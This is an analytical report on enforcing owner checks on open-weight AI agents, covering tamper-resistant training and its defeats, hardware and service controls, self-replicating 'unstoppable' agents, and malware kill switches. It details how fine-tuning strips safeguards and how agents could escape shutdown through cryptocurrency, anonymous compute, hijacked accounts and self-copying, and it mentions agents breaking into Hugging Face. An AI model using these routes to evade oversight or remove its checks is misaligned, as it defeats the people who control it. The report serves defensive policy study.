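Henderson and colleagues tried to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do as well to start from scratch. Their method simulates the attack over and over:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights.
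2. Measure how well the copy performs.
3. Adjust the original model so that the next copy will do worse, while keeping it good at a task the developer wants.

The test used a very small language model that read short biographies with the gendered pronouns replaced. The model was meant to identify each person's profession but not their gender. A simulated attacker tried 50 combinations of training settings, with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The protected model ended up no better at identifying gender than one that had started with random weights. An older method that didn't simulate attacks had no apparent effect.

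In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea, called TAR, to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. For the first three rows of the table, they had tried to remove expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking, and random guessing would score 25%. For the last row, they had tried to make the model's refusals of harmful requests more durable, and they attacked it with five kinds of fine-tuning.

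| Average result after the attacks | Ordinary model | Model with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security questions answered correctly | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity questions answered correctly | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 72.5% | 63.9% |

TAR worked quite well at keeping the missing knowledge out of the model but did little to preserve refusals. In the knowledge tests, it also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

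Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR models at a time when TAR's developers claimed the method resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They ran three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

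A defence that usually works in a single test can still be weak against a holder who keeps trying, because the holder needs only one successful attempt. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. On school-level maths problems, the later of the two TAR models they tested scored 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. On one set of harmful requests unrelated to the protected knowledge, it gave harmful answers 18.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. A tether with side effects like these would leave the hobbyist with an agent that was much worse at basic maths and easier to misuse.

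Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to resist, as makers of safes do. One standard rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a tether would give the agent's owner a realistic idea of how long the tether might withstand an attack.

### Self-destructing models since 2025

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes a stronger deterrent called SEAM, which arranges a model's weights so that fine-tuning it on harmful examples also damages its general abilities. If this worked for tethers, a holder who trained away the check would be left with a broken agent.

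A tether would be harder to protect this way, though. Harmful requests differ in content from harmless ones, so the trap can respond to that difference. The training examples that would remove a tether are ordinary tasks, such as answering a buyer's email, and differ from permitted training only because the proof is missing. A trap sensitive enough to catch them might also break the model when an honest owner taught it about a new range of lenses. The holder would also still have the original file, so a failed attempt to remove the tether would waste only time and computing power.

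Later tests suggest that SEAM and TAR are less robust than they first appeared. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both, along with three other defences, using attacks that included some with no training, and found the defences susceptible to simple attacks. It notes that earlier work had shown SEAM and TAR to be brittle when attackers slightly varied their fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examined three models including a small self-destructing Llama, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

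Even a defence that withstands thousands of training steps may be cheap to defeat. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to carry it out, because others can then use the altered copy, as they do with cracked games. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that an AI model can now help an attacker with the engineering.

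Defences are also difficult to compare because their developers have tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Few developers publish such tests when they release a model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harm before release. An owner who relied on a tether in the weights would often have no independent evidence of its strength.

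### Missing knowledge and unwanted behaviour

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the text a model is first trained on. The forum post on tamper resistance calls this the biggest advance so far. According to the post, ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps of fine-tuning and TAR fails after hundreds, while filtered models are among those that can withstand thousands.

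Filtering works because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. That advantage probably doesn't carry over to a tether. The agent has to know how to send email and make payments while it has an owner, so the weights must contain those abilities. Someone removing the tether only has to change when the model uses those abilities. TAR's results fit this explanation, since it was much better at preserving gaps in a model's knowledge than at preserving refusals.

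A developer could filter the training data so that the model never saw an agent use a tool without a proof from its owner. The closest evidence is Greenblatt and colleagues' toy experiment, in which locking a model from the start raised the number of examples needed to unlock it by a factor of two to four. That gain is modest, and a developer would have to retrain the whole model to get it.

Another option is to withhold part of the model itself. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes locks that make a model useless by changing a small number of especially sensitive weights. The key is a list of those weights and their original values. A holder without the key lacks those values, and guessing a password wouldn't supply them.

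But the key restores the whole model, and the holder can save the restored copy. If the hobbyist received the key on 1 January, the agent would still work years later without further contact with the key's issuer. A tether has to control who can continue using a model, but this kind of lock controls only who can start. Encrypting all the weights has the same weakness if the holder can copy the decrypted weights.

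### Locks on agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of an owner check trained into the model behind an agent. The locking experiments mostly used exam questions, short programs and medical advice. *Chain-of-Authorization* and the database study by Klisura and colleagues come closer because they cover permission to carry out operations. But they deal with whether a particular user has permission, and a tether also has to check whether the agent's owner is still there.

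A trained check would be more likely to make an error during an agent's task than during a chat, because the agent usually calls the model more times. Suppose a task takes 100 calls and the check is right 99.8% of the time, as in the medical test of SudoLM. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task without an error is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. In the other 18% of tasks, the agent would either stop work it was allowed to do or take at least one step it should have refused.

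Agents also read text from strangers. If an email contained text resembling the owner's proof, the model might accept it, as Su and colleagues' models accepted synonyms of their wake word. During a long task, the real proof might also be thousands of lines back in the model's input, where it could have less influence on what the model does next.

A good experiment would run the same agent with a timer in the program around the model, with a check trained into the model, and with both. The researchers would withdraw the owner's proof partway through a task and record how often the agent stopped. They would also record how often it stopped while the proof was still valid, and measure how many examples, hours and dollars it takes to remove each check. They should also replace the program with a newer one that has no timer, as an owner might do in a routine update before losing interest. A trained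 check could be more useful there, because it would stay in the model when the timer was gone.

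## Enforcement by the services and hardware an agent needs

Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove a check from it by further training, but they can't remove a check run by a company the agent depends on. An agent needs a model, a computer, a network address, accounts and a way to pay. The table shows who could refuse each of these to an agent without a valid owner.

| What the agent needs | Who could refuse | How soon a refusal takes effect | Substitute |
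|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company hosting the model | At the next call | Another host, or an open-weight model at home |
| Computing | The cloud company | Within minutes | Another cloud company, or a home computer |
| Network address | The internet provider or domain registrar | At once for a connection, up to a few days for a domain name | Another connection or name |
| Accounts | The mail provider, chat service or shop | At the next request, or when the current token expires | A new account, if the agent can pass the sign-up checks |
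| Payment | The bank, card company or issuer of a digital currency | At the next payment | A cryptocurrency that has no issuer |

These times start when the company decides to refuse. To make that decision, it would need a sign that the owner has gone, such as a lapsed entry in a register of agents.

The speed of shutdown matters most if the agent can copy itself. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a family of copies survives if it starts new copies faster than companies shut old ones down. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. If companies shut down each copy after an average of five days, the number of copies halves about every week. If they take 20 days, it doubles about every two weeks.

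### Finding another supplier

If 49 out of 50 companies hosting an open-weight model turned away agents without owners, such an agent could still use the fiftieth. Hu and Long report that Venice.ai already sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency and requires no account. Other networks rent out computing power in a similar way.

Accounts are harder to replace, because many companies check who is signing up. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of links between AI and cryptocurrency technology, cites tests of whether models could copy themselves onto outside machines. The models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled with identity checks and didn't complete the whole process.

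Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to show an ID before opening a bank account or renting AI chips. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *on the loose* argues that nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously. But an orphaned agent already has the accounts its owner opened, so a check at sign-up won't affect it until it needs a new account. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically to catch it.

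Payment providers can also refuse to serve an agent. Hadfield and colleagues want procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, but warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a blockchain signing key as a bearer asset, like cash, because whoever has the key controls the money.

Some digital money has an issuer. According to Allen and colleagues, new payment systems for agents rely mostly on stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions. They would need some other rule before freezing the tokens of an orphaned agent that has broken no sanctions, and the agent could switch to a coin that nobody can freeze.

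Hadfield and colleagues also suggest training models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly approves it. This could work for models that stay on their makers' servers, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could train the refusal away.

### Encrypted weights

Secure hardware could extend a developer's control to a machine in someone else's house. A trusted execution environment is a section of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists the main features of these environments: they verify a program before starting it, isolate its memory, protect its input and seal its stored data.

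A developer could use it to tether a model as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the holder only the encrypted file.
2. The holder's processor loads an approved program into the secure section and computes a hash of it.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and the hash, and also checks that the agent's owner has a current approval.
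5. The server sends the decryption key in a form that only this secure section can open.
6. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the secure section. After a week, say, it erases the key and has to ask again.

The holder never sees the decrypted weights and so can't save a copy of them, as a holder could with the locks described earlier. The program has to get the time from the server because the holder can set back the computer's clock. As with short-lived tokens, a one-week key adds at most a week to the exposure window that the owner's approval sets.

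Hu and Rong (2026) note in *Sovereign Agents* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips add secure sections to the graphics processors that run AI models. Allen and colleagues think these sections are probably the most practical way to keep a model secret while it runs on somebody else's machine. The main alternative, computing directly on encrypted data, is still too slow for large models.

The design depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that the manufacturer might have kept a copy of the built-in key, and that attackers may find flaws in the hardware. One successful attacker could publish the weights for everyone else, as happens with cracked games.

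It also can't help with models whose weights are already public, and the hobbyist could use one of those instead.

### Chips that need a licence

The chip could instead do the check, which would then apply to any model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal called offline licensing, so named because someone could carry the licence to a chip with no internet connection.

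1. The licence issuer writes a file stating how much work one particular chip may do. The file includes the chip's number and a licence number, and the issuer signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. It also rejects licences for other chips and licences older than the last one it used.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles or energy.
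4. When the work reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

Measuring work avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, but it works poorly as a tether for an agent that does little work. Suppose a licence allows 30 days of continuous use. The hobbyist's agent, which answers a few emails a day, might use the chip 1% of the time. The licence would last 3,000 days, or more than eight years, so a tether would also need an expiry date.

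The licence also covers the chip, not the agent running on it. A cloud company would renew the licences for its whole data centre, including the machines running orphaned agents, unless the issuer required the company to check each customer. A family with an orphaned agent running on its home graphics card would still have a reason to renew the licence if it also used the card for games.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a more ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that enforces rules about how people use the chip, which could include limits on the chip's location. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the rules should be updatable, because AI and AI policy change quickly. In principle, a rule could require proof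 that each agent has a valid owner, though both reports are mainly about international security and large-scale AI development.

FlexHEGs remain a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them conceptual and recommends working on offline licensing in parallel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects that most of the protections would go into new chips. Manufacturers might add some of them to existing hardware, but older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none.

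Security hardware usually protects its user from outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker and can work on the chip in private. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an attacker might alter the meter, bypass the part that slows the chip, or tamper with it while the power is off. The microscopes and ion beams used in such attacks are getting cheaper. An enclosure could detect a break-in and erase the chip's keys, but it would also have to let out the heat from a chip that uses hundreds of watts.

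False alarms are another problem. If each chip had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about ten a day. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so even rare false alarms could interrupt it.

### Keys an agent can't copy

Of the three hardware designs, sealed signing keys are the closest to everyday use. An agent needs a private key to sign payments, log in to servers or approve changes to software. A hardware keystore keeps the key inside a separate device, where neither the agent nor a thief can copy it, and works like this:

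1. The device generates the key and never releases it.
2. The agent sends the device a document to sign.
3. Software between the agent and the device checks whether the agent may sign it.
4. If so, the device returns a signature. The agent can use that signature but can't make another without asking again.

When the owner disconnects the device, the agent can't sign anything new. If the software also requires a current approval from the owner, the agent stops signing when that approval lapses.

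*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) built and tested a system that keeps an agent's signing key in hardware and works with standard programs for managing code and logging in to servers. It found that this stops theft of the key, but the device will sign anything that arrives through a valid session, so an attacker who tricks the agent can get signatures without the key.

The system therefore adds several checks, including limits on what each session may do. The researchers tested it in 12 scenarios, using hidden instructions to try to mislead the agent. None of the 144 attempts succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 2.6% for such attacks. The strongest guarantee applies only when the owner has specified the target of an action in advance. Otherwise the system asks a person, which doesn't work if the owner has died and there is no deputy.

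Sealed keys could also solve the problem of the hobbyist's wallet, which nobody else can empty or switch off. Algithami describes wallets that split the power to sign among several parties. The agent's machine could hold one part and a signing service the other, and the service would sign only while the owner's approval was current. A thief who stole one part could not sign with it alone. But the hobbyist would have to set this up before funding the wallet, and a deputy would need a way to recover the money.

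### When the hardware locks out the owner

The same hardware can protect an agent from its owner. The program inside the secure section generates the wallet key and account passwords itself, and the processor prevents anyone else from reading them. Attestation lets outsiders verify that the developer hasn't left a backdoor.

In *setting your pet rock free*, the AI company Nous Research describes an agent called TEE_HEE that had sole control of its own account on the social network X and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the arrangement locked out even the developers while the experiment ran. During that time, a developer who regretted starting such an agent could not log in to its account or take back its money.

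Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that rents out secure computing, took the idea further with Spore.fun, which they launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025).

Each Spore.fun agent created its own X login inside the secure hardware and issued a cryptocurrency token. It rented computing with the money the token raised. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was designed to destroy itself and return any remaining money to a common fund.

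The agents produced 13 offspring between the second and fifth generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Automated traders had wiped out the first generation by buying new tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers changed the launch procedure twice to protect later generations.

Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether the developers could stop the agents. Their case study reports that the developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent at will, but their later paper, *Sovereign Agents*, states that even the original developers could not terminate the agents. The case study is probably more reliable because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system.

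Sealing the keys and making the agent unstoppable are therefore separate choices. The Spore.fun developers could apparently stop a program whose keys they couldn't read. Stopping it might have left its money inaccessible to everyone, unless the program had a way to pass the money on.

X could also have stopped the agents from posting. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent that raises money by attracting attention on X depends heavily on X letting it post, however well the hardware protects its keys.

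Attestation could also help the owner, because a bank or cloud company could insist on proof that the agent is running a program with an owner check and an expiry date. Attestation shows only which code is running, so the company would have to know what that code does. Allen and colleagues describe a possible solution for private code, in which a language model inspects the code inside the secure section and publishes a verdict. They leave open how reliably the model would spot a hidden back door.

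### What could stop an "unstoppable" agent

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape and copy itself. Their paper cites research in which existing models copied themselves within a single machine, and a finding that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

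The survey discusses several controls for agents that use blockchains. A wallet could cap the agent's spending or its number of payments per hour. A circuit breaker could suspend the agent if it suddenly spent much faster than usual. These controls matter because blockchain payments are final, and an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage.

But somebody has to build the limits into the wallet or the services it uses. If an agent can open a second wallet without limits and move its money there, a cap on the first only slows it down. Allen and colleagues list as an open research question how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such agents when no single party has the power to intervene.

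One way to deal with a rogue agent is to isolate it instead of shutting it down. Hu and Fangting suggest that websites could stop listing the agent, stablecoin issuers could freeze its tokens, and the services that supply blockchains with outside data could refuse its requests. The agent might still exist, but it would be able to do less.

### When the money runs out

Hyperdimensional calls running cost the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply, because every copy of a model uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expresses the limit as a condition. An agent can support itself if

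expected income ≥ model use + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts.

It reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 a week. It also mentions an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At those rates, an agent would have about $32 a week left for everything else. However, the two figures come from different systems, and one good week is weak evidence of a lasting income.

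Agents still had difficulty doing steady work in 2025, when the best one completed only 2.5% of the projects in a test based on freelance jobs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this difficulty probably limits agents less now.

Savings can also keep an agent running without income. The original Spore.fun agent had about $114,000 in its wallet in May 2025. At a dollar an hour, that would last 13 years if the money kept its value, though the agent's actual costs may have been quite different.

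An agent that runs out of money on an ordinary server can be lost permanently, because the hosting company eventually deletes its files. If the agent runs on a blockchain, it only goes dormant. Hu and Fangting point out that its program and records stay on the chain, and anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. The sender doesn't have to be the owner or know what the agent does.

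A revived agent would still need a working model and the services its program relies on, some of which may have closed. But falling prices could let an agent resume without a new donor. If it stopped with $5 left because its next task cost $6, it could afford that task once the price fell to $4, provided something triggered the program again.

At home, the running cost is small enough to go unnoticed. If the hobbyist's computer drew 500 watts all day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the agent would add $2.40 a day to the household's electricity bill, or less if the computer was often idle.

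### Where refusal doesn't reach

A rule in one country doesn't bind a cloud company in another, and an agent can move its files to another country in minutes. *Self-Sovereign Agent* concludes that central control of such agents "affects prevalence, not existence". Central control is still worth having if most orphaned agents run on ordinary commercial services.

An agent running on stolen computing, such as a hijacked cloud account, has no bill of its own and can avoid being refused service, because a check on the account may find a real, living customer. It can keep using the account until the victim notices. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their weights stayed on OpenAI's own machines, and Hyperdimensional notes that someone could have cut the power as a last resort.

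Enforcement is harder on hardware already in people's homes. The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the size of each. At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB for its weights, plus some working memory. That fits on a high-end gaming card, and Epoch AI's results for such cards suggest that the models they can run are capable enough for many agents. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 GB, more than any single gaming card has, so its users would usually have to rent or buy much more expensive equipment.

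Licensing on future chips won't stop the cards people already own from working unless the makers can add it to those cards later. Google and the internet provider could still refuse to serve the hobbyist's home agent. A hobbyist who had lost interest wouldn't bother to find new providers, so the agent would stop answering buyers unless it could sign up with some by itself.

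## Expiry dates and kill switches in malware

Malware is software that someone runs on other people's computers without permission, usually to steal, spy or cause damage. Its makers have as little control over those computers as the developer of an open-weight model has over a hobbyist's computer. Some makers still built in limits, such as expiry dates and kill switches. Security researchers have published analyses of malware for decades, so there is a good record of how these limits perform.

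The known cases probably understate how often malware makers set limits and how often those limits worked, because a spying tool that deleted itself on schedule may never have reached a researcher.

### Early worms

A worm is malware that copies itself from computer to computer. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 web servers in under 14 hours. It was programmed to spread until the 19th of the month, then attack the White House website, and go dormant after the 27th. It began to spread again on 1 August, probably from machines that had never stopped because their clocks were wrong.

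Sobig, a 2003 email worm, came in several versions, most with an end date. Sobig.F appeared in mid-August and stopped mailing itself on 10 September. The dates let the author replace one version with the next without the two competing. The end date only stopped the worm from spreading, and an infected computer could still look for new instructions afterwards.

Welchia, another worm from August 2003, seems to have been written to help. It removed the Blaster worm, installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster used, and was due to delete itself in 2004. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged company networks within days, and its expiry date, more than four months away, was too late to prevent that.

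### Stuxnet's three years

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Many people suspect the United States and Israel developed it, but *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, finds no concrete evidence of who did.

The Stuxnet worm stopped copying itself to USB sticks on 24 June 2012. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* dates the release of the first known variant to 23 June 2009, so its makers had allowed it three years and a day. In Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), Liam O Murchu of the security company Symantec explained that checking the computer's date was one of the first things the program did. The worm could therefore stop without a message from its makers or help from the computer's owner.

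Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that the stop date left Stuxnet "neutered, rather than dead", because a copy already inside a centrifuge's control system would go on doing damage. He also thought that antivirus software had largely ended the worm's spread within a month of its discovery in June 2010. By that account, the stop date came almost two years too late to make much difference. It would have mattered more if nobody had found the worm, which is presumably what its makers hoped for.

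Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky, quoted by SecurityWeek, read the date as a sign that the makers expected to have retired or replaced Stuxnet by then. An earlier version supports this reading, because it was due to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009, eleven days after the makers released its first successor. It was due to stop contacting its control servers even earlier, in January 2009.

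### Flame's removal command

Researchers disclosed Flame, another spying program found mainly in the Middle East, in late May 2012. Its operators soon sent infected computers a command to remove it, according to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012). Symantec saw the command arrive on decoy computers it had deliberately infected. Vikram Thakur, a Symantec manager quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers* (2012), thought the operators were covering their tracks. He was surprised that they took the risk, since connecting to their own servers could have exposed them to anyone watching.

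Stuxnet had an expiry date, whereas Flame's operators used revocation, sending infected computers a command to remove it. The weakness of revocation was that the command reached only computers that contacted a server the operators still controlled, as IT World Canada reports. Flame had a built-in uninstall feature, but the operators sent a new module instead, and Symantec couldn't establish why. The module dated from 9 May, before the publicity about Flame, so the operators had apparently prepared for discovery.

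### Why makers set limits

Secrecy is the clearest motive for building an expiry date or kill switch into malware. Each infected computer is another chance for someone to find the program, and a spying tool that removes itself leaves less to find. Duqu, a tool related to Stuxnet, lasted 30 days on a computer, according to SecurityWeek.

Governments also have to consider law and diplomacy. Stuxnet had an end date, and each infected USB stick could also pass it to no more than three computers. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, said in 2012 that Stuxnet's limits looked to him like the work of government lawyers trying to reduce harm to bystanders. An end date also limits how long a worm can embarrass the government behind it by turning up in the factories of friendly countries. No government has published its reasons, so these are inferences from the code.

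Criminals usually want infections to last, because an infected computer keeps earning them money through spam, theft or rental to other criminals. O Murchu called planned shutdowns "very unusual" in malware generally. Sobig is an exception, but its author seems to have used end dates to manage versions and showed no sign of wanting the infections to end.

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks, and the testers' software commonly lets them set a date after which it stops, so that a forgotten copy doesn't outlast the contract. The Android version of Pegasus, a spying tool that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, could remove itself on command. It also removed itself if it couldn't reach its control server for 60 days. This second rule is a heartbeat with a 60-day limit, and it would have worked even if the customer had disappeared.

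### WannaCry

WannaCry was a ransomware worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to restore them. It began spreading through a flaw in Windows on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

*How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) is a first-hand account of how the WannaCry attack was stopped. MalwareTech is the pen name of Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher whose job was to track networks of infected computers. On the afternoon of the attack, he ran a copy of WannaCry in a test environment and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain as a routine step, and this stopped the attack. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because infected computers that contact a researcher's server reveal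 where they are. The WannaCry domain cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report that BGR quotes.

Hutchins didn't know at first that he had stopped the worm. Another researcher asked Hutchins for his copy of the program and couldn't get it to do anything. One of Hutchins's colleagues then read the code and concluded that registering the domain had set off the encryption, which caused some panic. A researcher at another company had already posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins settled the question by running the program twice. It did nothing while the domain was reachable, but encrypted his test machine when he made the domain unreachable.

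WannaCry tried to contact the domain before doing anything else, and continued only if it got no answer. Once Hutchins's server began answering, new copies quit as soon as they ran, but files that had already been encrypted stayed encrypted.

The reason for this check is still disputed. The Guardian described it as a deliberate kill switch, in case the worm's authors wanted to stop it. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test environments answer every request, even to domains that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered domain would suggest that a researcher was analysing the worm.

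Hutchins's explanation seems more likely, because a kill switch that anyone can trigger by registering a domain for $10.69 is a poor one. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers register such domains so often that someone was bound to register this one. But WannaCry's authors may have been careless, and they never explained themselves. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which makes WannaCry hard to classify as either state or criminal malware.

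The check worked backwards as a safety mechanism, because WannaCry stopped only when it received a response, whereas an agent that depends on a heartbeat stops when the signal is missing. Victims were therefore protected only while Hutchins's server was online and they could reach it. A company whose firewall blocked the domain as suspicious would have lost the protection. Attackers soon used Mirai, a large network of hijacked household devices, to flood the domain with traffic, and if they had knocked it offline, WannaCry would have started encrypting again.

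Hutchins warned that the worm's authors could remove the check. On 15 May a version appeared that used a different domain, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered that one too. The company's server was soon receiving about one connection a second. Other versions had no working check, and some were still spreading years later, though many of those had a damaged encryption component and did little except copy themselves. The original switch stopped the first worm within hours but had no effect on the altered copies that appeared within days.

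### Emotet and the police

Outsiders can sometimes stop malware by taking over the servers that control it. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers for installing other malware. Infected computers contacted the operators' servers about every fifteen minutes.

In January 2021 police in several countries took control of those servers. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes a network of several hundred servers that investigators took down "from the inside". According to the FBI's account in the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), police abroad replaced a file on one of the servers with their own, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The FBI said this file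 would "untether" the computers from the criminals' network. From then on the computers reported to the police.

The police left Emotet in place for three months so that they could identify victims and collect evidence. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the uninstaller ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. The police needed a connection to deliver the uninstaller, but once delivered, it could run even if the computer was offline that day.

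It is hard to tell how many computers this cleaned. The FBI counted about 1.6 million infected worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By 19 February only about 2,000 American computers had received the police file, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. For the April removal, German police reported redirecting more than 50,000 systems to their servers, while SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* gives roughly one million, which looks like an estimate of the whole network. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) reports that the uninstaller left behind any other malware installed through Emotet.

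### PlugX for seven dollars

PlugX is a spying tool that several Chinese state-backed groups have used since 2008. In 2020 one of them, Mustang Panda, added the ability to spread by USB stick. The operators later abandoned the server address used to control this version, but the infected computers kept contacting it.

In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought the address for $7, as The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports. Sekoia expected to find a few thousand victims.

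| What investigators counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses calling the server each day | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| Internet addresses calling it over six months | More than 2.5 million |
| US addresses calling it from September 2023 to December 2024 | At least 45,000 |
| US computers and networks cleaned | About 4,258 |
| Addresses that received a removal command in a ten-country campaign | 5,539 |

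One laptop can use many internet addresses in six months, and a whole office can share a single address, so the 2.5 million can't be compared directly with the 4,258.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia could have sent it to every infected computer it could reach. Sekoia held back because changing software on strangers' computers could be illegal, and offered to let each government decide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in removal, and ten carried it out. The campaign sent 59,475 commands, almost eleven per IP address. Several computers may have shared an address, or the same computer may have been reinfected from a USB stick. The command couldn't reach USB sticks or computers without an internet connection.

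Aimé and Meslay (2024), the Sekoia researchers who led the work, point out in *Unplugging PlugX* that such a "dead" network is still dangerous, because anyone who acquired the address or could intercept traffic to it could send the infected computers any command. Criminals could have bought the address for the same $7.

### The authority to delete

The FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure for both the Emotet and PlugX operations. The rule lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers in five or more court districts if criminals have damaged them. For Emotet, the FBI asked for warrants only as a precaution, since foreign police had replaced the file. For PlugX, the FBI sent the removal command itself, working with French police, who by then had access to the server.

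A judge had to renew the PlugX warrants about every two weeks, and there were nine between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI tested the command first to make sure it left other files alone. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the FBI asked to delay telling victims because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware.

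German law was less clear. The police said their work on Emotet was securing evidence, but BornCity suspected in *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021* that changing a victim's computer might count as sabotage under German law. In November 2026 the Bundestag approved new powers against cyberattacks, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house agreed. The original bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), would let federal police delete or alter malicious data on the system an attack comes from, without the owner's knowledge. It would allow intrusions that could expose data on a private system only when there is an urgent danger, and normally only with a court order.

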